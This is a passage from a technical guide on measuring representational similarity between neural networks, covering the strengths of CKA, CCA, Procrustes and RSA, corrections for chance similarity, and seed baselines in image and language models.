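| Measure | Score in the example | Can rotation change it? | Can stretching change it? | What has most influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1 | no | no | all directions equally |
| SVCCA | 1 | no | only by changing which components it keeps | the components kept, equally |
| PWCCA | 1 | yes, through the weights | yes, through the weights | directions prominent in the first network |
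| Linear CKA | 0.47 | no | yes | directions with high variance in both networks |
| RSA | 0.5 or −0.16 | depends on the distance used | yes | the pattern of distances between inputs |
| Procrustes distance | 0.63 (0 is a perfect match) | no | yes | high-variance directions, but less so than in CKA |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0 | no | yes | which inputs are closest together |

These scores are all valid because they measure different properties. A score of 1 is the right answer to whether a linear readout could recover the same facts from both layers, while a score near 0 is more informative about whether the networks group the inputs in the same way.

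### When units outnumber inputs

CCA has a more serious problem in wide layers. It is invariant to invertible linear transformations, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* proves that any measure with this property gives practically every representation the same score when the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs.

Suppose invertible linear transformations don't change a similarity score. Suppose also that there are three inputs and three units, and that X and Y are two representations whose rows are linearly independent, as they nearly always are in practice. Then X has an inverse, and multiplying X by X⁻¹Y gives Y. Since X⁻¹Y is invertible, X and Y must have the same score against any third representation, even if X comes from a trained network and Y is random noise. When there are more units than inputs, adding rows to make both matrices square and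 invertible leads to the same result.

Layers with more units than examples are common in image networks, where a layer can have a separate activation for every feature at every position in the image. Some layers have more units than there are images in the whole training set. Rotation can't turn one arbitrary set of points into another, so CKA and Procrustes distance still distinguish representations in such layers, although a researcher has to correct their scores for chance similarity.

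The researchers also devised a practical test. If two networks differ only in their seeds, the layer of the second network most similar to, say, the fourth layer of the first should be its fourth layer. They trained ten copies of a small 10-layer image classifier from different starting weights and counted how often each measure matched the layers correctly:

| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
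|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression (predicting one layer from the other) | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without the division that removes scale | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, two versions | 9.9% and 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, two versions | 1.4% and 10.6% |

PWCCA matched layers about as accurately as guessing at random among nine or ten. Nonlinear CKA matched 99.3% of layers correctly at its best setting, but only 80.6% at the setting that gave the most weight to small distances.

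The test doesn't require reruns to be similar in any absolute sense, only that layers at the same depth be more similar than layers at different depths. CKA does not always do better on it. The researchers repeated the test with ten translation transformers, using the activations for 75,804 tokens, and every measure did far better than chance. With activations taken right after the normalisation step, PWCCA matched 88.5% of the layers and linear CKA 78.6%. At another point in each layer, one version of CCA reached 95.2% and linear CKA 73.6%. The poor results for CCA in image networks are therefore no reason to rule it out for a language model with plenty of text to run through it.

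### Two tests of a measure

A good similarity measure should respond to changes that matter and not to other changes. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* provides a test for each requirement, calling the first sensitivity and the second specificity.

The specificity test checks whether a new seed affects the score more than it should. The researchers took five pairs of BERT models with different pretraining seeds and compared each layer of one model in a pair with every layer of both. PWCCA failed, as the first section showed, because changing the seed made more difference to the seventh layer than moving to any other layer of the same network. Under CKA, the seventh layer was clearly closer to the other network's seventh layer than to the fourth or tenth layer of its own network. Procrustes distance fell between the two, since layers had to be four or five apart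 before the difference in depth exceeded the difference between seeds.

For the sensitivity test, the researchers deleted the principal components of a BERT model's last layer one at a time, starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict from the remaining components whether a film review was positive or negative. They also calculated the distance between the reduced layer and the original, and noted when it first exceeded the average distance between reruns.

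| Measure | Components deleted before the distance exceeded the seed baseline | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start, 50% is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Under CKA, the BERT layer could lose all but about 23 of its 768 components and still differ from the original no more than a rerun does. By that point, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance.

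The formulas explain both failures. The researchers consider two layers whose components point in the same directions but have different sizes, as in the example with the cat and the truck. CCA ignores size, so the many small components, where seeds differ most, count as much as the few large ones. In CKA, a component's influence grows with the fourth power of its size, so the largest components almost entirely determine the result. Procrustes distance reduces to the sum of the squared differences in size, which gives the small components some influence without making them dominant.

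### Some seed differences are real

Reruns can differ in ways that affect what they do, and a measure should reflect that, so the measure with the smallest distance between reruns is not necessarily the best. The researchers therefore also compared the distances with differences in behaviour. From each collection of representations, they picked the one with the highest accuracy on a task, calculated how far every other representation was from it, and checked whether the more distant ones were also less accurate. The table gives the rank correlations for the language models, where 1 would mean that distance and difference in accuracy always put the representations in the same order.

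| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | sentiment, read out with a probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | sentiment, read out with a probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | sentence pairs whose shared words suggest the wrong answer | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
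| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The third row, the most relevant here, covers 100 copies of a single BERT model, each fine-tuned on the same task with a different seed. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. PWCCA and Procrustes distance tracked these differences better than CKA, even though the distances were computed only on ordinary sentences. Some of the sensitivity to seeds that counted against PWCCA in the specificity test therefore reflects real differences between the networks.

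No measure did well in the last two rows, where both seeds varied, or on 100 image classifiers tested on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures, where the average correlation was about 0.06. Procrustes distance had the highest average for the language models, at 0.58 against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. That lead is small, and a stronger reason to choose Procrustes distance is that it was never far behind the best measure in any row.

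### How the choice can reverse the verdict

These results imply that if a new objective changed the last layer of BERT about as much as deleting 70% of its components does, its effect would be larger than the seed's under PWCCA but smaller under Procrustes distance or CKA.

The opposite result is also possible. Suppose the new objective changes the seventh layer so that it resembles what used to be the tenth. CKA would show a change larger than the seed baseline, while PWCCA would show a smaller one. A researcher who used only one of these measures would reach opposite conclusions in the two cases, even if the calculations were correct.

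In a full grid of networks, pairs with different objectives also differ in their seeds, so even a small effect of the objective adds to the distance between them. But if the measure barely responds to the kind of change the objective causes, the increase will be slight, and it may take many more networks to distinguish it from noise.

### What later benchmarks found

The largest comparison of measures so far is by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*. It covers 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Three of its six tests have the same form as a comparison between objectives. The researchers trained groups of networks, usually five per group with different seeds, and changed one thing from group to group:

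- how many of the training labels were random,
- how reliably an artificial clue in the training data gave the answer away,
- how heavily they altered the training examples, for instance by distorting images.

They then checked whether networks in the same group were more similar to each other than to networks in other groups. Their main score for this is 1 if every same-group pair is more similar than every cross-group pair. A measure that ranked the pairs at random would score roughly the share of same-group pairs, which is 0.44 with two groups of five networks and 0.17 with five groups. The table shows the results for BERT on film reviews and for ResNet-18 on photographs:

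| Measure | Random labels: BERT | Random labels: ResNet-18 | Clues: BERT | Clues: ResNet-18 | Altered examples: BERT | Altered examples: ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| SVCCA | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Linear CKA | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| RSA | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
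| Jaccard similarity (10 neighbours) | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.79 |

Most of these measures separated the groups well for the image network, but none scored above 0.64 for BERT, even though a network that has memorised random labels has learned something very different from one that recognises sentiment. Failing to find a difference between objectives in a language model is therefore weak evidence that there is none. The BERT models started from the 25 copies that Sellam and colleagues pretrained, and differences between those copies may have hidden some of the effect of fine-tuning.

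Preparing the data differently can matter as much as changing the measure. On the random-label test for BERT, scaling every representation to the same overall size lowered the score of Procrustes distance from 0.86 to 0.49, probably because training on random labels had changed the size of the activations. On the same test with photographs, scaling made almost no difference (0.72 with it and 0.70 without).

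No measure had the best average rank over the six tests for language, images and graphs alike. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. *ReSi* recommends CKA or distance correlation (a similar measure based on distances) for language models and Jaccard similarity for image models. Procrustes distance consistently ranked in the better half. These rankings come almost entirely from the last hidden layer, so they may not hold for the middle layers that many studies of training objectives examine.

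Similarity measures can also be judged by how well they agree with behaviour. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 image networks on 20 datasets. For each pair of networks, they measured how similar the representations were and how similar the answers were, including shared mistakes. Answer similarity correlated at 0.70 with Procrustes distance (turned into a similarity), 0.66 with linear CKA, 0.53 with RSA, 0.30 with linear regression and 0.22 with CCA. The measures of answer similarity also agreed with each other more (0.85 on average) than the measures of representational similarity did (0.58).

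This supports using CKA and Procrustes distance for large differences between networks. It is weaker evidence about seeds, because the set included both trained and untrained networks and several architectures, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not fully explore differences in starting weights. They also obtained the answers by training a linear classifier on each representation, so reading out the activations differently could change the ranking.

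In *A Data-Driven Typology of Vision Models from Integrated Representational Metrics*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring the effect of objectives. They grouped 35 image networks, all trained on the same images, into families by architecture and by whether training used labels. They then calculated how far the average similarity within families exceeded the average between families, in units of the typical spread of the scores. This gap was 3.95 for RSA, 3.91 for linear CKA, 2.96 for Procrustes distance, 1.55 for PWCCA and 1.02 for SVCCA. So the same families can look clearly distinct or poorly separated depending on the measure. However, networks within a family differed in more than their seeds.

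Combining seven measures into one gave a much higher figure, 11.84. The method, which comes from biology, strengthens similarities that several measures share and weakens those that appear in only one. This sharpens the boundaries between groups, which makes the method useful for sorting networks into groups but less useful for estimating the size of an effect. Wu and colleagues recommend returning to the individual measures for detailed analysis.

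The most recent of these studies, *From Layers to Networks* by Khandait and Gerken (2026), used networks from *ReSi* that differ only in their seeds to test whether reruns with more similar representations also have more similar accuracies. Under CKA, the correlation was 0.48 for SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, but −0.06 for BERT. For the image networks ResNet-18 and VGG19, it was 0.36 and −0.20. Under Procrustes distance, the correlation ranged from −0.14 for BERT to 0.46 for SmolLM2. A measure that works for one architecture may therefore be useless for another, even on the same task.

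They also proposed a version of CKA that covers several layers at once. It converts each layer's table of similarities between inputs into the probabilities of a random walk, which is more likely to step between two inputs if the layer places them close together. Multiplying the tables for several layers gives the probabilities for a walk that takes one step in each layer. CKA then compares the resulting tables for two networks. The correlation with accuracy rose to 0.43 for BERT and 0.58 for SmolLM2. On the antonym sentences, where the earlier measures had done poorly, it rose from at most 0.24 to 0.41, and on the sentences with numbers it rose from 0.12 to 0.20.

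Getting this improvement also requires choosing which layers to use, and the best choice depended on the test. Layers spread over the whole network worked best for predicting differences in accuracy, while the deepest layers worked best for predicting differences in individual answers. Khandait and Gerken say that their measures, like the others, do not perform well on everything.

### Picking measures before seeing the results

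A researcher who tries many similarity measures can probably find one that shows a gap between objectives and another that doesn't. It is safest to choose two or three measures that are sensitive to different properties of the representations, and to record the choice before computing any score between objectives.

Linear CKA and Procrustes distance are a reasonable starting pair. Both work when units outnumber inputs, both agreed comparatively well with behaviour in the study by Bo and colleagues, and they weight the smaller components differently. The choice of a third measure depends on the question. Mutual nearest neighbours or Jaccard similarity suits image networks and questions about which inputs a layer groups together. PWCCA or mean CCA is better for testing whether two layers hold the same linearly readable information, provided there are many more inputs than units. RSA adds little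 to CKA, because the two are mathematically equivalent with suitable centring.

The plan should also specify whether to scale the representations to the same size, which distance and correlation to use in RSA, how many neighbours to count, and which layers to compare.

The researcher can then test the measures on the reruns alone. One test is whether each measure matches the layers of one rerun to the same layers of another. Another is to delete principal components from a layer until its distance from the original layer exceeds the seed baseline, which shows how large a change the measure could miss. Neither test uses networks trained on different objectives, so replacing a measure that fails cannot bias the result towards a particular conclusion.

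The plan should also specify which measure will decide the main question and how to interpret disagreement among the others. If the gap appears under Procrustes distance but not under CKA, the objective has probably changed the smaller components, which can still carry information that the network uses. If it appears under CKA but not under CCA, the objective may have changed only how strongly the layer expresses the same information, or the differences between seeds may be large enough under CCA to hide the effect. The component-deletion check helps distinguish these explanations because it shows how much of a layer must be removed before the change measured by CCA exceeds the difference between reruns.

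## Choosing inputs and layers, and removing chance similarity

The researcher runs every network in the grid on the same test inputs and chooses which layers to compare. The choice of inputs and layers affects the similarity scores. With too few inputs, even unrelated representations look alike, and networks with very similar representations on one kind of input may differ on another.

### Why unrelated representations score above zero

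Linear CKA compares two tables of dot products, one from each network. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of an input's representation with itself, which is a sum of squares and so can't be negative. When CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry, the diagonals raise the score even if the networks have nothing in common.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for random data. Suppose there are n inputs, both layers have d units, and every activation is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

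1. A diagonal entry is the sum of d squares that average 1, so it is about d.
2. An entry off the diagonal is the sum of d products of unrelated numbers. It averages 0, and its square averages d.
3. The top of the CKA fraction gets about d² from each of the n diagonal positions, or nd² in total. The other products are positive as often as negative and roughly cancel.
4. The squared entries of one table add up to about nd² on the diagonal and n²d elsewhere, or nd(n + d). The other table has the same total, so this is also the bottom of the fraction.
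5. CKA is therefore about nd² / nd(n + d), which simplifies to **d / (n + d)**.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a formula that comes to d / (n + d + 1) in this case, which is practically the same. The table shows the chance score for 768 units, the width of BERT's layers, and for a wider layer:

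| Inputs | Chance CKA, 768 units | Chance CKA, 4,096 units |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.04 |

Real layers usually score lower by chance than this, because their activations vary much more in some directions than in others. What matters is then the effective dimension, which Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, calculate from the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the principal components:

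effective dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If ten components have equal variance and the rest have none, the effective dimension is 10. In the earlier example with the cat and the truck, the variances are in the ratio 4 to 1, which gives 25/17, or about 1.5. Replacing d with the effective dimension gives an approximate chance score for a real layer. With 1,000 inputs, a 768-unit layer with an effective dimension of 50 would score about 0.05 by chance, not 0.43.

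Chance affects other measures differently. For mutual nearest neighbours, Gröger and colleagues prove that the average chance score is k / (n − 1), or 0.01 for 10 neighbours and 1,000 inputs, regardless of width. In their simulations, RSA also stayed near zero, probably because it leaves out each input's comparison with itself. Procrustes similarity rose with width, as CKA did, and PWCCA approached its maximum once there were as many units as inputs.

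### How chance distorts the gap

Chance also raises the score of networks that really are similar. If c is the CKA that two networks would have with unlimited inputs and b is the chance score, their expected score with a limited sample is about

c + (1 − c) × b

provided that both layers have the same effective dimension. The lower the true similarity, the more chance adds to it, so the gap between reruns and cross-objective pairs shrinks by a factor of 1 − b. Suppose that reruns would score 0.90 with unlimited inputs and cross-objective pairs 0.60. If the chance score is 0.43, they will score about 0.94 and 0.77, and the gap falls from 0.30 to 0.17.

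Chance can also create a gap where there is none, if the two objectives produce layers with different effective dimensions. Suppose that networks trained on objective A have an effective dimension of 50, those trained on objective B have one of 400, and every pair would score 0.60 with unlimited inputs, whether or not the two networks share an objective. If γ₁ and γ₂ are the effective dimensions of the two layers, the analysis by Chun and colleagues implies an expected score of about

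(c + √(γ₁γ₂) / n) / √((1 + γ₁/n)(1 + γ₂/n))

as long as the researcher uses all the units and no input has unusually large activations. This gives:

| Pair | Unlimited inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two A networks | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Two B networks | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| One of each | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

With 1,000 inputs, the seed baseline is the average of 0.62 and 0.71, or 0.67, while the between-objective similarity is 0.61. This gap of about 0.06 comes entirely from the small sample. With 10,000 inputs, the false gap is less than 0.01.

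### Correcting for chance

The simplest remedy is to use more inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) found that 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate linear CKA accurately for a dataset the size of ImageNet, which has over a million. It is easy to get many tokens from text, but tokens from the same passage tend to have similar representations, so 100,000 tokens from a few long documents are less useful than 100,000 from many short ones.

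If more inputs are not available, **debiased CKA** removes the diagonal terms that cause the problem:

1. For each network, compute the table of dot products and set the diagonal to 0.
2. From every other entry, subtract its row total divided by n − 2 and its column total divided by n − 2. Then add the total of the whole table divided by (n − 1)(n − 2). This replaces the usual centring.
3. Put the two new tables into the ordinary CKA formula.

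Unrelated representations now score about 0 on average, and individual scores can be slightly negative. An updated version of *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* already included this correction, but Murphy and colleagues note that researchers kept publishing results with ordinary CKA. To show the risk, they compared image classifiers with brain scans of people who had looked at the same 720 images. In one brain region, ordinary CKA barely changed when they shuffled which scan went with which image. Debiased CKA was about zero for all the shuffled scans, and it detected a small genuine similarity in the primary visual cortex.

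Debiased CKA comes out too low when the researcher uses a random sample of units, which saves memory in very wide layers, instead of every unit. Chun and colleagues calculate that sampling multiplies the score by about 1/√((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/q₂)), where γ₁ and γ₂ are the layers' effective dimensions and q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of sampled units. With 100 units sampled from each of two perfectly matching layers whose effective dimension is 100, the score would be about 0.5 instead of 1. The error grows with the effective dimension, so it can also differ between objectives. Chun and colleagues offer a further correction, designed mainly for brain recordings, where researchers can't measure every neuron.

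The third remedy, **shuffling calibration**, works with any measure. Gröger and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Compute the score s for the two representations.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including the original, and find the threshold τ that only the top 5% exceed.
4. Calculate the calibrated score, where s_max is the measure's highest possible value, usually 1:

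calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0)

A score no higher than τ becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. In the earlier example, reruns scored 0.94 and cross-objective pairs 0.77. With a threshold of about 0.44, the calibrated scores are about 0.9 and 0.6, which restores the original gap. The calculation takes little compute for CKA, because shuffling only rearranges a table already computed. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers.

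In simulations, Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. But the two should differ when the representations have different effective dimensions. In the example with objectives A and B, calibration returns the same-objective pairs to about 0.60 but the mixed pairs to only 0.56, which leaves a false gap of 0.04. Debiased CKA gives about 0.60 for every pair. Debiasing is therefore the better correction for CKA, and calibration by shuffling is more useful for measures that have no debiased version, such as mutual nearest neighbours.

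Shuffling also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as the tokens of one sentence or several crops of one photograph, the shuffles must preserve the grouping, for instance by exchanging inputs only within a group.

### A trend that mostly disappeared

According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, networks develop increasingly similar representations as they become more capable, even if one processes images and the other text. Gröger and colleagues tested this on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. For each pair they took the highest score over all combinations of layers, and then correlated these scores with the capability of the language model. They did this before and after calibration:

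| Measure | Correlation with capability, before | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

More capable models tend to be wider and deeper. Greater width raises ordinary CKA by chance, and greater depth gives more combinations of layers from which to pick the highest score. Debiasing corrects only for width, which probably explains why debiased CKA still had a correlation of 0.65 before calibration. The agreement on nearest neighbours remained after calibration, so the researchers conclude that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together but not on the overall arrangement of the inputs.

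Even after calibration, all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance. This is easy to achieve, because two networks that process the same photographs will nearly always be somewhat related, whatever their objectives. Even a p-value of 0.005 from shuffling therefore can't replace the seed baseline. That baseline needs the same correction for chance as the cross-objective scores.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

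Correcting for chance doesn't remove similarity that comes from the inputs themselves. Two photographs with nearly the same pixels produce nearly the same activations in the early layers of almost any network, trained or not. Two networks can therefore both have similar activations for the same pair of images just because the images have similar pixels, and adding more images of the same kind doesn't change this.

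Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two random networks by adding large random numbers to all the weights of a trained image classifier. The first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original classifier and a copy fine-tuned on other photographs. The example used only 20 images and ordinary CKA, so chance may account for part of both scores.

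Their remedy, deconfounded CKA, removes the part of each table that the inputs can explain:

1. Compute a table K⁰ of dot products between the raw inputs, for instance between the pixels of the images.
2. For each network's table K, find the multiple of K⁰ that fits it best. By least squares, the multiplier is Σ K⁰ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)².
3. Subtract this multiple of K⁰ from K.
4. The result may no longer be a valid table of dot products. To repair it, set its negative eigenvalues to zero and rescale what is left.
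5. Compute CKA between the repaired tables.

This lowered the similarity of the random networks to 0.43 and that of the original and fine-tuned classifiers to 0.72, so the random networks scored lower, as one would expect. Cui and colleagues also compared a classifier trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and counted how many of these pairs scored clearly above pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 pairs did so with deconfounded CKA, compared with none or 28% with ordinary CKA, depending on how the researchers had made the random networks. From the fifth block on, no more than 4% did so with either version. Deconfounding assumes that the similarity of the inputs carries over linearly, which becomes less plausible in deeper layers.

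Removing inherited similarity may not be appropriate when comparing objectives. Training a network to reconstruct images may favour keeping the similarities between their pixels, while training it to name objects may favour discarding them. Subtracting K⁰ would hide part of this difference, which is a real effect of the objective. Deconfounded CKA is most useful as a second score in early layers, where ordinary CKA may be so close to 1 for every pair that it cannot show a gap.

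Comparing untrained networks layer by layer addresses the same problem without changing the measure. If untrained networks are as similar in some layer as trained reruns are, the architecture and inputs may be enough to explain the reruns' similarity in that layer.

Training can make networks less alike, as it did for Hermann and Lampinen's texture networks, so the untrained score is not a floor to subtract from the others. It is more informative to also compare the trained networks with untrained ones. If the networks for one objective stay close to the untrained networks in a layer and those for the other objective do not, the gap in that layer may reflect how much each objective changed it rather than a difference in what the networks learned.

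### Which layers to compare

If all the networks have the same architecture, the simplest choice is to compare layers at matched depth, such as the fourth layer of one network with the fourth layer of another. But two networks may form similar representations at different depths. If one objective moves a representation from the fourth layer to the sixth, the fourth layers will look different even though both networks contain much the same representation.

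The alternative is to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. With 12 layers in each network, this means picking the highest of 144 scores, which tends to be high even if none reflects a real relation. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations with unrelated layers, the highest CKA score rose as the number of layers in each network increased from 2 to 128. Calibrating each score separately and then taking the highest did not solve the problem.

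The calibration has to repeat the whole search. For each shuffle, the researcher reorders the inputs in the same way for all layers of one network, recomputes all 144 scores and keeps the highest. These highest scores determine the threshold τ.

Calibration removes the part of this inflation that is due to chance, but searching for the best match can also narrow a real gap between reruns and networks with different objectives. Reruns usually match best at the same depth, so the search adds little to their scores. Networks with different objectives may have several layers that match about equally well, and taking the highest score then raises their results more. Comparing layers at the same depth is therefore safer for the main comparison. The full table of layer scores is still worth examining because it can reveal a shift in depth. If the fourth layer best matches the fourth layer in reruns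 but the sixth in networks with the other objective, the objective has probably caused such a shift.

The answer can also depend on which layers the researcher compares. In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, the networks separated by objective only in the last few layers. Comparing only the middle layers would have shown almost no effect of the objective, while comparing only the last layer would have made the effect look typical of the whole network. It is better to choose several depths in advance and report the gap at each.

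A transformer layer produces separate activations for every token, so the researcher must also choose how to get one row per input. The options include averaging over the tokens, taking the last token, or using the special summary token that some models have. Gröger and colleagues averaged over tokens in the language models and used the summary token in the vision models. A comparison of two objectives should use the same rule for both, since the last token may hold different information from the average.

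### How much the test inputs matter

Ciernik and colleagues examined how much similarity scores depend on the test inputs. They computed linear CKA for every pair of 64 pretrained vision models on each of 23 image collections. Of the models, 30 were trained to classify images, 20 were trained on images without labels (self-supervised), and 14 were trained to match images with text. The collections included everyday photographs, flowers, aircraft, satellite pictures and medical scans.

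The scores changed from one collection to another, most of all for pairs of models with moderate similarity. The ranking of the pairs was more stable. The correlation between the scores on two collections averaged 0.76, but it varied a good deal (standard deviation 0.12), and scores on the aircraft and medical image collections correlated poorly with those on most of the others.

The stability of the scores depended mainly on the training objective. Relative similarities were most consistent across image collections when both models in a pair were self-supervised, and least consistent when one was a classifier and the other an image–text model. Architecture made little difference, and model size mattered less than the objective. The researchers suggest that classifiers and image–text models learn features tied to the categories in their training data, and that these features transfer poorly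 to images outside those categories.

They also offer the choice of layers as another explanation. They took the representations of classifiers from the layer just before the output, but those of most self-supervised models from a layer that may be further removed from the training task. If scores are generally more stable in layers further from the task, part of the apparent effect of the objective would come from the choice of layer. Comparing several layers of each model could settle this.

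The study used models that other people had already trained, so their attributes are correlated. Only image–text models were trained on the largest datasets, which have billions of images, and no image–text model was trained on either version of ImageNet. All nine models trained on the larger version of ImageNet were classifiers. So a difference between image–text models and classifiers could come from the training data as easily as from the objective. The 37 models trained on the smaller version of ImageNet allow a fairer comparison because they include both classifiers and self-supervised models, but they also differ in architecture and training recipe.

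Unlike a small grid of specially trained networks, a collection like this can show which attributes are associated with similarity among the models people actually use, and whether a pattern holds across many architectures. But it cannot isolate the effect of the objective, and without reruns it cannot show how much of the difference between two models comes from the seed. Its findings are best treated as hypotheses to test with a grid.

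### Choosing test inputs for a grid

Similarity scores depend on the inputs, so the gap between reruns and cross-objective pairs may vary from one collection of inputs to another, and may be absent on some. For example, if an objective changes how a network represents faces, the scores will not reflect that change when none of the test images contains a face. The seed baseline and the between-objective similarity must therefore be computed on the same inputs, and it is safest to use inputs from more than one source.

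One source of inputs should be held-out material of the kind all the networks trained on, so that the scores do not reflect memorised examples. Another should be unlike anything they trained on. Inputs that resemble only one group's training data need more care. On the ungrammatical sentences in Yang and colleagues' experiment, for example, a gap might arise only because the prediction networks had not trained on anything similar. This explanation becomes less likely if the gap is as large on grammatical sentences, a kind both groups trained on.

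Similarity scores should be computed separately for each source of inputs. If a researcher mixes photographs with line drawings, almost every network will place the two kinds far apart. This distinction can then account for most of the variance, and CKA will be close to 1 for nearly all pairs of networks because it gives the most weight to directions with high variance.

If the gap appears on every source of inputs, it is unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of one source. If it appears on only some, the conclusion should name them, and how they differ from the others is a clue to what the objective changed. Resampling inputs within a source gives error bars for that source, but it can't show what would happen with a different one.

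## How much networks differ when only the seed changes

Published estimates of the seed baseline range from nearly perfect agreement to less than half. The estimates come from different layers, similarity measures and network widths, which explains much of the variation.

### Ten copies of the same classifier

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of each of two image classifiers, All-CNN-C and All-CNN-7, on the ten categories of CIFAR-10. The copies had different starting weights but saw the same images in the same order. Copies of the same classifier differed little in accuracy, ranging from 84.4% to 85.9% for All-CNN-C and from 77.6% to 78.95% for All-CNN-7.

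The researchers compared the copies layer by layer using RSA. They used 1,000 test images (100 from each category) and defined the distance between two images as one minus the correlation between their activations. For every pair of networks, they correlated the two sets of 499,500 distances and squared the result to get the share of variance the two sets have in common. They call this share representational consistency, and they averaged it over all 45 pairs.

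The copies were very similar in the first layer, but consistency fell with depth. The researchers then repeated the experiment with ten copies of AlexNet, a larger classifier, trained on ImageNet. The table also gives the approximate correlation before squaring, because most other RSA studies report that figure:

| Network | Lowest consistency in any layer | Same result as a plain correlation |
|---|---|---|
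| All-CNN-C | 44% | 0.66 |
| All-CNN-7 | 71% | 0.84 |
| AlexNet | 62% | 0.79 |

The decline is not always steady. In AlexNet, consistency was lowest in fc6, the first fully connected layer, and had risen back to 84% by the layer just before the output.

To judge the size of the seed's effect, Mehrer and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two halves with the same categories but different photographs. They trained five networks on each half and compared networks that had the same starting weights but were trained on different halves. Consistency fell about as much as it had when only the starting weights changed. A researcher who trained one network on each half, from different starting weights, could easily attribute to the photographs a difference that the seed alone could produce.

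### Categories agree better than single images

The low figure for All-CNN-C comes mostly from how images are arranged within each category. Mehrer and colleagues averaged the last-layer activations for the 100 images in each category and compared the distances between the ten averages. Consistency was 88%, against 44% for single images. Averaging by itself makes scores more stable, so they also averaged random groups of images, which gave lower consistency, mostly between 14% and 81%. For distances between images of the same category, consistency fell with depth about as much as it did for the full set of distances.

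The training objective helps to explain this. A classifier has to separate cats from trucks, but two photographs of cats can swap places within the group of cats without causing errors. The objective also allows any arrangement of the categories that keeps them separable, but the copies still arrived at similar arrangements, perhaps because cats look more like dogs than like trucks in the training images.

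The seed baseline therefore depends on the choice of test inputs. If a new objective changes how a network arranges whole categories relative to one another, the change should stand out against a baseline of 88%. A change in how the network arranges images within one category is much harder to detect, because reruns already differ a good deal in that arrangement.

Consistency also depended on the length of training and on dropout. It was highest after the first pass through the training data, then declined as the copies became more accurate, and levelled off after about 50 passes. Training with a dropout rate of 60% raised consistency in the last layer from 44% to 65%. At a rate of 80%, overall consistency started to fall again, and even the category averages agreed less (74%).

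### Studies that found reruns close together

van Assen, Nishida and Fleming (2020), in *Visual perception of liquids*, trained 100 copies of a small network to estimate the viscosity of liquids in short computer-generated films. The copies differed in both starting weights and data order, yet their average CKA was just under 1.0 in the first layer and still 0.90 in the last.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* also found substantial agreement between reruns. In an intermediate layer, the two directions with the largest variance arranged the test images similarly in two reruns. But the reruns shared only a limited number of directions. In the 64-unit layer before the output, they shared about ten, the same as the number of categories.

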